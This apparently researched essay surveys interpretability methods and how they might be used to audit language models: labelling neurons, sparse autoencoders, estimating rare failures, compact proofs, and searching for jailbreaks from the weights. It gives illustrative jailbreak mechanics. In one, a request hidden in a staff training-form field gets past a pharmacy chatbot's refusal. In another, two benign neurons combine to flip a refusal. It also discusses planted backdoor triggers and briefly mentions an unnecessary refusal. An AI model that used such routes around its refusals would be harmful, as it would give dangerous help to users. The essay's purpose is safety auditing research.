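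The rival explanation is superposition. Toy networks show that it can happen, but Cammarata claims that it is rare in larger networks. He attributes the difficulty of interpreting InceptionV1's last layer to flaws in the network's design and to weak tools. He retrained the network with later design improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, and found 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The larger ones had separate neurons for particular kinds of car, while the smaller ones had a single neuron for many kinds.

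Neurons may not always be the best units to label, even in InceptionV1. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the network's early layers and found curve detectors that were not apparent from single neurons and filled gaps in the known set.

### What counts as a correct label

The figures that made the essay famous come from different tests.

| Model and year | Share of neurons | What the neuron had to meet |
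|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, 2023 | 1.7% | A short explanation accounts for over half the variation in its activations |
| GPT-2 XL, 2026 | About 70% of a sample of 500 | It has one main meaning |
| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | About 90%, counted by pole | It has one main job, often with small related offshoots |

The 1.7 per cent figure comes from a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI, in which GPT-4 wrote the explanations. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, gives the count as 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons. Hindustan Times, which reports the 70 per cent figure, does not mention any test that the neurons had to pass. Even for the same model, the rise from 1.7 to 70 per cent therefore reflects both better labels and an easier standard. A neuron can have one clear main meaning while its activation still varies in ways that a short explanation does not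 predict. Mowshowitz likewise warns against reading the change from 1.7 to 90 per cent as a like-for-like improvement.

A sample of 500 also leaves a margin of error of about four percentage points. If the estimate of 70 per cent is right, about 92,000 of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons do not have one main meaning.

The figure for Qwen3-32B counts poles, the positive and negative sides of a neuron, because a neuron in a modern language model can take large values in either direction, and the two may mean different things. Another 7 per cent or so of poles have two related jobs, and Cammarata does not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 per cent. If a neuron's two poles were independent, about 81 per cent of neurons would have one main job at each pole.

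Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and the audits preliminary. He writes that the share depends on how weak an activation the auditor still counts and on what the auditor regards as "one thing". He added an overall number only because early reviewers wanted one. Among the neurons he examined more closely, about 97 per cent were not arbitrary mixtures when he counted only strong activations, but these samples were small.

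Other researchers divide the same kind of evidence more finely and find more meanings. *NeuronScope* (2026) treats the texts that strongly activate a neuron as a mixture of several groups and writes a separate explanation for each. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) finds that one unit responds to several distinct concepts, though an earlier automated method had given it a single meaning. Neither result refutes Cammarata, who expects related offshoots, but people are good at finding a common thread after the fact. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* illustrates Cammarata's idea with an invented neuron for sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles and insulin, all produced in Italy. Such a label is useful only if people can use it to predict what else will activate the neuron.

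### Testing the labels

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, tested labels in this way. They had AI agents run experiments on neurons of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and write a description of each. A separate language model then used the descriptions in three tests:

- It judged whether a neuron would respond to a passage or whether the passage was random text, and was right 95 per cent of the time.
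- It predicted the neuron's activation at each token. In passages where the neuron was strongly active, these predictions could repair 73 per cent of the repairable damage from ablating the neuron.
- It wrote new texts, which activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The first test is lenient. If a neuron responds only to reports of knee injuries in basketball, the label "sport" would still separate most of the passages that activate it from random text. The second test is stricter, because the prediction must be accurate enough to partly substitute for the neuron.

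The third is the most useful for an audit. A description of a part was enough to produce an input that strongly activates it, whereas most activation-level tools do not show which inputs to try. An auditor who found a neuron with an alarming label could therefore test it at once, but would still need to know what other activity must accompany the neuron's activation for the model to misbehave.

All three results concern strong activations, and Tigges and colleagues argue that these account for most of the neurons' effect on the model's output. When they ablated the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations each time the model ran, its average loss rose by only 2.9 per cent. But an average can hide a large effect on rare inputs. Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, found that different concepts can occupy different ranges of one neuron's activation. They could alter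 one concept with less damage to others by changing the neuron only within that concept's range. A label based on a neuron's strongest activations may therefore omit what the neuron does at weaker ones.

Tigges and colleagues also acknowledge that some neurons do have several unrelated meanings. One of their examples is a neuron for Colorado with a rare second mode for tornadoes. An agent could easily have missed that mode if none of the texts it examined mentioned tornadoes, and the label "Colorado" would then have passed most tests. A backdoor's trigger would be even easier to miss, because it would be much rarer in ordinary text than tornadoes.

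A label can also describe what activates a neuron but omit what the neuron adds to the model's output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines both. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the name "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Its existing automated description covers only when the neuron is active and does not mention John.

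In the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron's output added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. This supports Cammarata on an important point, but the result depends a lot on whether concepts are counted on a single prompt or across all of a neuron's inputs. The John neuron adds only one concept on any one prompt, but its inputs include both passwords and scripture.

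### Why lists of features are incomplete and unstable

Most features in a sparse autoencoder have readable labels, but the autoencoder never reproduces the model's activations exactly, and the part it misses has no label. In the attribution graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a similar gap hid the cause of an unnecessary refusal.

A small average error gives little reassurance about rare failures. Suppose a feature is active on one token in ten million. Leaving it off the list adds only a ten-millionth of its usual squared strength when active to the average error, so including it barely improves the result that training optimizes. Training will fill the list with more common features first.

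Researchers also choose the length of the list, and no length is obviously right. With a short list, an autoencoder may have one feature for dogs, while with a longer one it may have separate features for breeds and none for dogs in general. Two autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points also learn partly different lists. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, a layman's guide to the field, reports that different teams' feature maps of one model did not match, and that the maps rarely did better than simpler methods.

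*Methodological disaster zone*, a commentary from Stanford, makes a similar criticism. It cites AxBench, a benchmark that compares ways of detecting and steering concepts inside language models, on which sparse autoencoders did worse than simple baselines. Their value was also doubtful in the hidden-objective audits, where a text search could do much of what they did. A readable label doesn't show that a feature reflects something the model learned, because autoencoders trained on transformers with random weights also produce features that people can label. The usual summary scores often fail to distinguish these autoencoders from ones trained on real models.

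A list of neurons avoids some of these problems. Two auditors who open the same file will find the same 307,200 neurons, though they may label them differently. Together, these neurons account for the whole output of the feed-forward layers, apart from some fixed constants. The list still leaves out attention, which determined much of what happened in the weapon jailbreak on Haiku.

Neurons have also not yet outperformed trained tools at safety work. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons by their labels and outputs and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a search for keywords or similar texts, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering the model's behaviour with neurons worked about as well as using trained methods.

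According to *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, an auditor who treats a list of labelled features as a full description of a model must assume that the model's entire computation consists of separate features and that each one stands for something a person can interpret. The essay points out that the first assumption could be true without the second. In that case, a complete list would contain many entries that nobody could label.

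### Harmless neurons in combination

An OpenAI employee who posts as roon wrote that Cammarata's essay might be remembered as a major moment in scientific history, while several interpretability researchers thought it sound but less important. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, OpenAI had held talks with Goodfire about a possible acquisition or partnership, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

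Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", IBTimes UK reports. He thinks Cammarata's definition of a single meaning is too loose and that several of the examples still look like mixtures of meanings. He also objects that even correct labels for individual neurons would not show what the neurons mean in combination. Hindustan Times gives the example of a neuron for pointed objects that becomes part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks.

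Suppose a model refuses a request when "Sorry" scores higher than "Sure", and that for some harmful request "Sorry" scores 5 and "Sure" scores 0. The pointed-object neuron and the sock neuron each add 3 to the score for "Sure". Either one alone leaves "Sorry" ahead, so the model still refuses. If the request mentions both pointed objects and socks, "Sure" reaches 6 and the model complies, even though both neurons are labelled correctly.

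GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons make

307,200 × 307,199 / 2 ≈ 4.7 × 10^10

pairs. An agent that checked one pair per second would need about 1,500 years, but 10,000 agents would finish in 55 days. Checking every pair is therefore expensive but not absurd for a model of this size. If the agents wrongly flagged one harmless pair in a million, they would also produce about 47,000 false alarms.

But the same neurons make about 4.8 × 10^15 groups of three, which would take the 10,000 agents about 15,000 years to check. In the example, three neurons that each add 2 to the score for "Sure" would also defeat the refusal, but any two of them would not, so checking every pair would miss this failure.

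One reply is that most combinations never matter. Cammarata makes a similar point about a circuit that he and Chris Olah found in 2019, in which a car feature appeared to spread over several dog neurons. They took this for superposition, but he now says that nothing later in the network uses that combination, so nothing was hidden in it. An auditor could use the same test to discard pairs that no later part of the model uses.

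The results on sparsity also reduce the number of pairs to check. If only the strongest 7.8 per cent of activations mattered in GPT-2 XL, as in the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, about 24,000 neurons would matter at a given token, making about 290 million pairs, or 0.6 per cent of the total. But different pairs may matter at the next token, and the auditor has to run the model on some text to find out which. This limits the search to combinations that the text happens to produce, whereas someone writing a jailbreak is looking for others.

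The stored weights could in principle give a list that does not depend on any text, since they determine how strongly each neuron's output feeds into later ones. That list would be hard to shorten because crowding leaves weak connections between very many neurons, and because the final scores add up contributions from all over the model. The output matrix added the effects of the pointed-object and sock neurons without a third neuron that took input from both. *Signal in the Noise* (Gong et al., 2026) gives a reason not to dismiss weak overlaps as noise. Gong and colleagues found patterns of interference shared by two small models, and used them to shift the behaviour of much larger ones, including Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, in predictable ways without access to the larger models' internals. The patterns matched human intuition only weakly, so sensible-looking labels would be a poor guide to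 them.

### What AI agents could check

Cammarata expects agents to run experiments on an enormous scale, but his case does not rest on their checking combinations one by one. He thinks that each neuron they explain will make its neighbours easier to explain, as in a crossword. Larger models should help, because their neurons are narrower. He also suggests that understanding a whole network may be easier than picking out the parts that bear on something vague like deception. He calls this last and most hopeful part of his argument highly speculative.

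Agents can work through a model's neurons one at a time. The *Neuron Persona Library* records an experiment that raised or lowered the activation of each of a model's 442,368 neurons individually and asked the model who it was. In about 4 per cent of the 884,736 answers, the model claimed to be something other than an AI. Testing every pair of neurons this way, with each neuron either raised or lowered, would take about 442,000 times as many answers. The experiment also asked only one question, and a neuron that doesn't affect who the model says it is may still affect how it answers a request for malware.

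Software can also find some useful groups of neurons without testing every possible group. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) looked for groups in Llama-3.1-8B that support a common computation, without specifying the computation in advance. It found thousands, for tasks such as grammatical agreement, copying and arithmetic. On 10.3 per cent of new prompts, a group of at most 128 neurons in a single layer passed the study's tests for being both necessary and sufficient. This is progress on combinations, but no group that small passed on the remaining prompts, about 90 per cent of the total.

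Errors in the labels also add up. If 97 per cent of labels are right and mistakes are independent, an explanation that involves 150 neurons, about as many parts as Bushnaq and colleagues needed for the word "her", has only a 1 per cent chance of having every label right. Many of the mistakes would be harmless, and Cammarata's crossword effect should expose some of them. But an auditor who wants to rule out a failure cannot assume that the remaining mistakes are unimportant.

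Labels have been more useful when the auditor could compare a model with an earlier version of it. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron of a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original, which helped an auditor find hidden behaviours, including backdoors, in model organisms. They also found that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in pretraining, so a model with a planted flaw may have much the same labels as the original. Their results suggest that a model may retain knowledge it appears to have lost. Most of the methods they tested for making a model forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, in some cases through a mechanism resembling a backdoor.

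## Estimating rare failures from weights instead of samples

An auditor who cannot list a model's failures may still be able to show that they are rare. The usual way is to draw prompts at random and count how many go wrong. If a model fails on a share *p* of prompts, the chance that *n* random prompts all pass is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below *p*, the tester needs enough clean trials to bring this chance down to 5 per cent:

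(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, for small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*. Ruling out a failure rate of one in a billion therefore takes three billion trials without a failure. A system that checked 1,000 answers a second would need about 35 days and would have to start again whenever the developer changed the model. A single failure would raise the number needed to about 4.7 billion trials.

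### Forecasting from small tests

Extrapolation can reduce the number of trials needed. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate each test query's elicitation probability, the chance that the query produces a particular bad behaviour. They found that the largest elicitation probability in a set of queries grows predictably with the size of the set. Suppose the largest is one in a million among 1,000 queries and one in 100,000 among 10,000. If the trend continues, the worst of ten million queries will produce the behaviour about once in 100 attempts.

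These forecasts held across up to three orders of magnitude of query volume, for behaviours including help with dangerous chemical synthesis and attempts to gain power. This is probably the most practical method in this section for a developer about to release a model to ordinary users, but it needs a trend to extrapolate. If a model has a backdoor, the largest elicitation probability might stay near zero throughout the test, then jump to nearly one when the first user types the trigger.

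### Probabilities too small to sample

The Alignment Research Center, which develops mathematical methods for predicting what neural networks will do, wants estimates that do not depend on such a trend. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) defines a task called low probability estimation. The task is to estimate how often a model's output has a property that a program can check, given the model and a precisely specified distribution of inputs, even when the property is too rare to turn up in a sample.

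In their experiments, the rare event is that the model gives one chosen token the highest score. They used transformers with one, two and four layers and eight kinds of random text, such as strings of hexadecimal characters and fragments of Python code ending in a colon. They drew each token independently of the others, so even the English text is a jumble of words. They ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs of each kind to find the true probabilities, then picked tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. The rarest of these would have come up only about four times, so their "true" probabilities are rough. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times, and with so few runs plain sampling would almost always give an estimate of zero.

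Wu and Hilton compared two approaches. Importance sampling draws inputs from a different distribution, one that makes the rare event more likely, and corrects for the change by giving each input a weight:

weight = probability under the original distribution / probability under the new one

Suppose a single input causes the failure, and its probability is one in a million under the original distribution and one in ten under the new one. Each time it comes up, it counts as 1/100,000 of a failure. In 100 draws it comes up about ten times, so the estimate is 10 × (1/100,000) / 100, or one in a million, which is correct. One version of the method uses gradients to find tokens that raise the target's score and makes them more common at each position. Another moves from input to input by changing one token at a time, with a procedure adapted from GCG, the search that contestants used to look for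 planted triggers.

Activation extrapolation starts with ordinary random inputs. The main version, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, records the model's activations just before the output matrix. It splits each activation into a part in the direction that favours the target token and a remainder, then combines every such part with every remainder. This turns 65,536 real activations into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the estimate is the share of these for which the output matrix would produce the target token. The estimate is accurate only if the two parts are independent. A simpler version fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score, then uses the curve to estimate how often the target would score highest.

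Importance sampling runs the model throughout and has to find inputs that make the model fail. Activation extrapolation runs the model only to collect activations, then calculates an estimate from them, which can be above zero even if none of the inputs produced the target output.

Both versions of importance sampling outperformed Quadratic Logit Decomposition, which outperformed the bell-curve method. The bell-curve method was barely better than giving the same well-chosen number every time. *Low probability estimation*, a summary of a talk on this research, says that the team has since moved to theoretical work on simpler networks.

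Wu and Hilton remain interested in activation extrapolation because importance sampling cannot work when failing inputs are too hard to find. They give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, which is a scrambled code. It is infeasible to find an input that produces a particular code, but we can estimate that code's probability by treating the outputs as random.

Parulekar and Liu (2026) found in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that importance sampling often returns zero for the rarest tokens, which an auditor could mistake for a sign of safety. Wu and Hilton used a score that is undefined for an estimate of zero, so they first adjusted each method's estimates using the known true probabilities. A real auditor could not do this, because those probabilities are what the auditor is trying to estimate.

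The score also penalizes underestimates more than overestimates. If *r* is the true probability divided by the estimate, the loss is *r* − ln *r* − 1. An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, and one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4. Parulekar and Liu designed a score that allows estimates of zero and lets the user choose how much more to penalize underestimates.

They also propose another estimator that works on activations. It breaks a rare event into a series of less rare ones. For example, nine steps that each have a one-in-ten chance give a combined chance of one in a billion. At each step, it keeps the artificial activations closest to producing the target and generates new ones near them. When the score penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, this estimator beat the strongest earlier method on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied on the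 two-layer model. When the score penalized underestimates much more heavily, Quadratic Logit Decomposition could do better because it tends to overestimate, so an auditor worried about catastrophes might prefer it even though it is more biased. Both methods rely on a simplified picture of the activations, and their estimates will be wrong if that picture is wrong for rare inputs.

All these experiments concern a single output token, which a developer could block. Wu and Hilton point out that the same framework can cover more realistic failures. For example, a model could count as writing buggy code if GPT-4 outputs "yes" when asked whether the code has bugs. The auditor still has to specify the failure beforehand, and an estimate from activation extrapolation does not show which inputs cause it.

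### Proofs that use an explanation of the weights

Unlike these methods, which give estimates, a proof can give a guarantee. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tested whether understanding a model's weights makes such a proof shorter. The study trained 151 small transformers to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each had one layer with one attention head and no feed-forward layer, and their average accuracy was 99.92 per cent.

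There are 64^4, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, so a computer can prove the accuracy of one of these models by running it on all of them. That approach fails for longer inputs and larger vocabularies. The alternative is to use the weights to work out how the model operates. The attention head attends mostly to large numbers and copies what it attends to into the output. Each increase of one in a number multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4. The order of the numbers hardly matters.

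Attention takes a weighted average, so if no single distracting number can cause an error when it fills every distractor position, no mixture of them can either. The proof therefore only has to check combinations of the largest number, the last number and one distractor, and there are fewer than 64^3 (about 262,000) of these. Shorter proofs avoid checking each combination by bounding whole tables of weights at once.

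| Proof | Operations | Accuracy it guarantees, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 2^47 | 99.92% |
| Check combinations of three numbers | 2^25 | 95.31% |
| Use limits on whole tables | 2^21 | 70.2% |
| The same, without a technique for combining the limits more tightly | 2^21 | 34.9% |

The second proof used an understanding of the model to cut the work about four-million-fold, but its guarantee is looser. It guarantees 95.31 per cent accuracy, which allows a failure rate of up to 4.69 per cent, nearly 60 times the real one. By the formula at the start of this section, 64 trials without a failure would rule out a rate that high with 95 per cent confidence. The proof gives certainty, but its bound is far too loose to rule out a failure that occurs once in a billion inputs.

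The guarantees are loose because a proof must hold even if the parts the explanation leaves out take the most harmful values possible, an assumption Gross and colleagues call pessimal ablation. Suppose 10,000 unexplained parts can each shift a score by 0.1 in either direction. If the shifts are random, they mostly cancel and typically add up to about 10. In the worst case they add up to 1,000, and a proof has to allow for that unless we can explain why they cancel.

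The researchers ran into this problem even in their tiny models. The table that determines attention consists almost entirely of one simple pattern, about 620 times stronger than the next, so replacing the table with that pattern causes only a small error. But the table is a product of several matrices. When the researchers simplified each matrix separately and assumed the errors combined in the worst way, their limit on the total error was orders of magnitude too large, which made the resulting guarantee worthless. They suspect that larger networks often have no short explanation of why such errors don't build up.

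*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends using compact proofs to grade explanations, since a more faithful explanation should give a tighter guarantee from a shorter proof. Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates of what typically happens, as the Alignment Research Center does.

### Estimates made without running the network

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) illustrates what such estimates could achieve. Suppose an output counts as a catastrophe only if three conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million, and an analysis of the network shows that they are independent. The probability of a catastrophe is then 10^−18. Sampling would take about 10^18 runs to find one, but three million runs are enough to estimate the probabilities of the three conditions separately. But if the analysis is wrong and the three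 conditions always occur together, the estimate is a trillion times too low.

The Alignment Research Center conjectures that every network has an explanation, no longer than the network's own description, that lets an algorithm estimate the network's average behaviour at least as accurately as sampling does with the same amount of computing. It calls this the matching sampling principle. People need not understand the explanation, because only the algorithm uses it. The algorithm must also be "mechanistic", a term for which the Center has no formal definition. The Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes a mechanistic algorithm as one that never assumes untested inputs behave like tested ones.

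For a single unit, we can calculate both the average output and the chance of a rare output from the weights and the input distribution, without running the unit on any inputs. Suppose the output is max(0, 3*a* + 4*b*), where *a* and *b* are independent inputs that follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The sum 3*a* + 4*b* then follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation √(3² + 4²) = 5, so the average output is 5/√(2π), or about 2. The output exceeds 30 only when the sum is more than six standard deviations above its mean, which happens about once in a billion inputs.

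In a deeper network, the ReLU operations distort the bell curves, and later layers mix the results. The Center's method, cumulant propagation, therefore describes the activations at each layer more fully, using numbers called cumulants that summarize a distribution. First-order cumulants are the averages, second-order cumulants show how much activations vary and how they vary together, and higher orders measure departures from a bell curve. The algorithm starts with the cumulants of the inputs and uses the weights to calculate those of each layer in turn. It can only track cumulants up to some order, because a layer of 256 units has about 16.8 million third-order cumulants and 4.3 billion fourth-order ones. Storing them more compactly reduces the resources needed for the higher orders.

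*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) tested this on random-weight networks made only of feed-forward layers, with 256 units per layer. With four hidden layers, the best versions of the method sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the operations. With eight hidden layers, versions that tracked fourth-order cumulants began to do worse than sampling.

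For rare events, the team estimated how often a unit's input exceeds a high threshold. With about as much computing as 5,695 sample runs, the typical error was under 30 per cent for probabilities near one in 570,000. Sampling with the same amount of computing would be less accurate than guessing zero. The method was more accurate than all the competing methods down to probabilities of roughly one in 57 million. These comparisons measure computing in arithmetic operations, not running time. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* acknowledges that the algorithms often take longer to run than sampling, because nobody has seriously optimized them for real hardware.

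This method works from the weights and estimates rare events without having to find one, but it applies to networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Random weights keep the activations close to bell curves, so the low-order cumulants describe them well. Training can make particular higher-order cumulants important, and the algorithm would need a way to identify which ones to track. In 2025, the Alignment Research Center reported partial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer, in which training adjusts only the final weights. But even for a model with just 432 weights, from its *AlgZoo* collection of small trained models, the Center would consider it "a major research breakthrough" to match sampling.

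The Center hopes to get the missing information by recording each piece of structure as it forms during training. This could also help if a developer deliberately scrambles the finished weights, since cryptography suggests that scrambling can defeat any efficient analysis of them. In *Returning to ARC*, the Center's executive director writes that nobody can predict mechanistically how often GPT-5.6 will solve randomly generated maths problems, although anyone can measure it by running the model. He gives the Center about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete.

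### Inputs that an attacker chooses

Even a perfect estimate would apply only to the distribution of inputs the auditor specified. Wu and Hilton used jumbled tokens, Gross and colleagues made every sequence equally likely, and the Center's recent results assume inputs that follow a bell curve. The forecasts by Jones and colleagues apply to further queries of the kind they tested.

Someone writing a jailbreak does not draw prompts from any of these distributions. Suppose a model fails only on one string of five tokens, from a vocabulary of 100,000. A random string of that length has a 1 in 10^25 chance of matching it, so the model would pass any average-case test, but an attacker who finds the string can make the model fail every time.

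The compact proofs have the same weakness unless they guarantee 100 per cent accuracy. A proof of at least 95.31 per cent accuracy on 16.8 million inputs allows up to about 787,000 failures and doesn't identify them. An attacker needs only one input that fails, and the real models fail on about 13,000 on average.

Nobody can write down the distribution of ordinary prompts, so the Center is willing to learn it from samples while still analysing the model through its weights. *A Mike's-Eye View* argues that this is safe because nothing has shaped the natural world to fool a model's examiners, whereas training may have shaped the model to do so. That argument does not cover jailbreaks, because attackers deliberately choose prompts that make the model fail.

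Wu and Hilton suggest using a distribution that gives every possible input a nonzero probability. A low enough estimate of the probability of catastrophe would then rule out failures on attackers' inputs too. But if all 10^100 prompts of 20 tokens were equally likely, a single failing prompt would have a probability of 10^−100, and the estimate would have to be accurate at that scale. The definition of catastrophe would also have to be very strict, because a model given so many strange inputs would sometimes produce bad outputs by accident.

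*Competing with sampling* describes a more targeted plan: one process keeps changing the input distribution to make catastrophes more likely, while another trains the model to make them less likely. Shifting the distribution towards failures makes their probability easier to estimate, so the method would not need to be accurate to 10^−100. However, the process that changes the distribution has to find the regions where attackers will look, and a low estimate would be little evidence of safety in any region it missed.

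## What a weight-level search for jailbreaks would require

An auditor cannot specify the distribution of attackers' prompts, so some researchers hope to find jailbreaks by studying the mechanisms inside the model. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that developers can currently discover a jailbreak only by trying inputs. If they could look inside a model, he wrote, they might be able to "systematically block all jailbreaks".

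Amodei did not spell out the steps. The six requirements below are an analysis based on where existing methods stop short, and someone else might well divide them differently:

1. an account of the model's computation that leaves little out
2. a description of how the parts of that account interact
3. a definition of forbidden output that software can apply
4. a way to get from a dangerous internal state to text that produces it
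5. a statement of what the search covered
6. a cost that the developer of a very large model could bear

In a hypothetical example, a pharmacy chain runs a chatbot that must never explain how to alter a prescription so that a pharmacist will accept it. The chatbot refuses when a customer asks directly, but nobody has noticed that it answers when the same request appears in a blank field of a staff training form. An auditor has the model's weights but no particular reason to test forms.

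### An account that leaves little out

The auditor first needs a list of the model's working parts that includes those behind this failure. Suppose there are three: a feature for filling in forms, one for knowledge about altered prescriptions, and one for harmful requests that normally leads to a refusal. According to Amodei, Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but even a small model may contain a billion or more. A list of 30 million would cover about 3 per cent of a billion features, and if the three were drawn at random, the chance that the list included them all would be about one in 37,000. A feature for something as common as forms is probably easier to find than a narrow one about altered prescriptions.

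A longer list would help, but nobody knows how long it would need to be. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team explains why it has turned away from complete reverse-engineering. One reason is that methods such as sparse autoencoders still have a significant approximation error, which "shows no signs of going away". The team also does not know how small the error would need to be.

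Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, and Laura Hiscott argue in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that compressing a model into its main features loses the edge cases, where the risks often are. An account of the pharmacy's chatbot could describe its ordinary conversations almost perfectly and still omit whatever it does with training forms.

### How harmless parts combine

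Even with a complete list of features, the auditor would see three unremarkable ones, each with a sensible function. Barez, in *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, points out that a flat list of concepts omits the relations between them, such as one concept feeding into another. He proposes recording these relations in graphs, but his paper is a research agenda, not yet a working system.

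In the pharmacy's chatbot, attention links the form's field labels to the decision to refuse. The shares of attention that a token gives to other tokens add up to 1, so a larger share for one leaves less for the rest. Suppose the activation of the harmful-request feature is 5 times the share that "alter" gives to "prescription", and the chatbot refuses when the activation is above 2. On a direct request, the share is 0.8 and the activation is 4, so the chatbot refuses. On the form, the field labels take most of the attention. The share falls to 0.3 and the activation to 1.5, so the chatbot answers.

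The labels are unrelated to prescriptions or harm, so an auditor who examined only the features that lead to refusal would miss them. She would need a rule covering every kind of text that can push the share below 0.4.

Switching parts off is a less reliable check on such a rule than it seems, because other parts may make up for the loss. DeepMind's team lists this self-repair among the obstacles to understanding models. If the auditor switched off the form feature and another part took over its work, the chatbot would still answer, and she would wrongly conclude that the feature wasn't responsible. The team also notes that random sampling, long conversations and the use of outside tools make a model's computation much more complex. Amodei expects a model to contain millions of interacting circuits, but when he wrote, researchers had found only a small number, by hand.

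### A definition that software can apply

A pharmacist could apply the rule about prescriptions without much trouble, but a search program needs a test that gives a yes or no for any answer. Such a test is hard to write because the chatbot also helps staff spot altered prescriptions, and advice to check for a second colour of ink also helps a forger. The test must also recognize when the chatbot spreads a forgery method over several replies.

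Any such test will make mistakes, and a search can make them much more common. Suppose a language model acts as the judge and wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000. In a million answers to ordinary customers, it would raise about 100 false alarms, few enough for a person to read. But a search that steers towards whatever the judge flags will also steer towards the judge's mistakes, and might return thousands of them without one real failure. A test can also miss real failures. DeepMind's team warns that a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions could do very well on a benchmark and miss strategic deception.

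Testing for jailbreaks is easier with a fixed set of questions, which Anthropic used when it paid outsiders to attack the filters that block help with biological weapons. A judge can learn to grade answers to a few known questions fairly well, but the results cover only those questions.

### From an internal state back to a prompt

The auditor can now describe the dangerous state, in which the chatbot's knowledge of altered prescriptions is active and the share of attention is below 0.4. But a customer can only type text, not set activations, so the auditor has to find text that produces this state or show that none does.

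Short prompts probably can't produce most conceivable states. Suppose the running list at one position holds 4,000 numbers, each counted only as high or low. There are then 2^4,000, or about 10^1,204, possible patterns, but only 10^100 prompts of 20 tokens. At 241 tokens there are more prompts than patterns, so counting alone no longer shows that any pattern is impossible to produce.

There is little evidence that anyone can take this step. DeepMind's team cites the claim that a single direction in the activations controls refusal. If that is true, removing the direction should jailbreak the model, but this changes the activations, not the prompt. The team also suggests testing an explanation by writing adversarial prompts by hand, or by finding the smallest edit to a prompt that changes the model's behaviour as predicted. Both are good tests, but the first depends on a person's ingenuity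 and the second starts from an existing prompt.

Gradient-guided search, which contestants used to look for planted triggers, can work backwards from a target to tokens, but its failure to find a prompt does not prove that none exists. A search over descriptions might suit the pharmacy better. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes "abstractive red-teaming", which looks for categories of user request that reliably make a model violate its intended character. "Requests inside a training form" could be such a category. The auditor could score each category by how close it brings the chatbot to the dangerous state, without waiting for a bad answer. This would no longer be a purely weight-level audit, because she would be running the model on inputs again, but the target would still come from the weights.

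### What the search covered and what it cost

If the search finds only the training-form failure, the pharmacy needs to know what the search covered. The auditor's statement might cover single messages in English of up to 200 tokens, under the chatbot's current instructions, with the software always choosing the most likely next token. It would then not cover customers who send the form in one message and the request in the next, or customers who write in Polish.

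The auditor can also estimate how many failures she missed within those limits. Suppose two teams search separately, and one finds 30 failures and the other 20, with 12 in common. The second team found 12 of the first team's 30, or 40 per cent. If its 20 failures are also 40 per cent of the total, there are about 50 failures, and the two teams together found 38 of them. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake similarly. The estimate will be too low if some failures are easy for both teams to find and others are hard for both, which is likely when the teams use the same tools.

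A developer would have to repeat all this whenever the weights change. Hendrycks and Hiscott cite a study of DeepMind's Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, in which researchers spent months finding the parts involved in one task. When the format of the task changed slightly, those parts explained less of the model's performance. Parameter decomposition could also take a lot of computation. Bushnaq and colleagues used an importance network eight times the size of the model. At that ratio, gpt-oss-120b would need one with more than 900 billion weights, though the ratio may not have to stay the same. The search would be easier in models trained to be readable, but DeepMind's team sees no sign that the training techniques will become efficient enough for frontier models.

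### A fair trial

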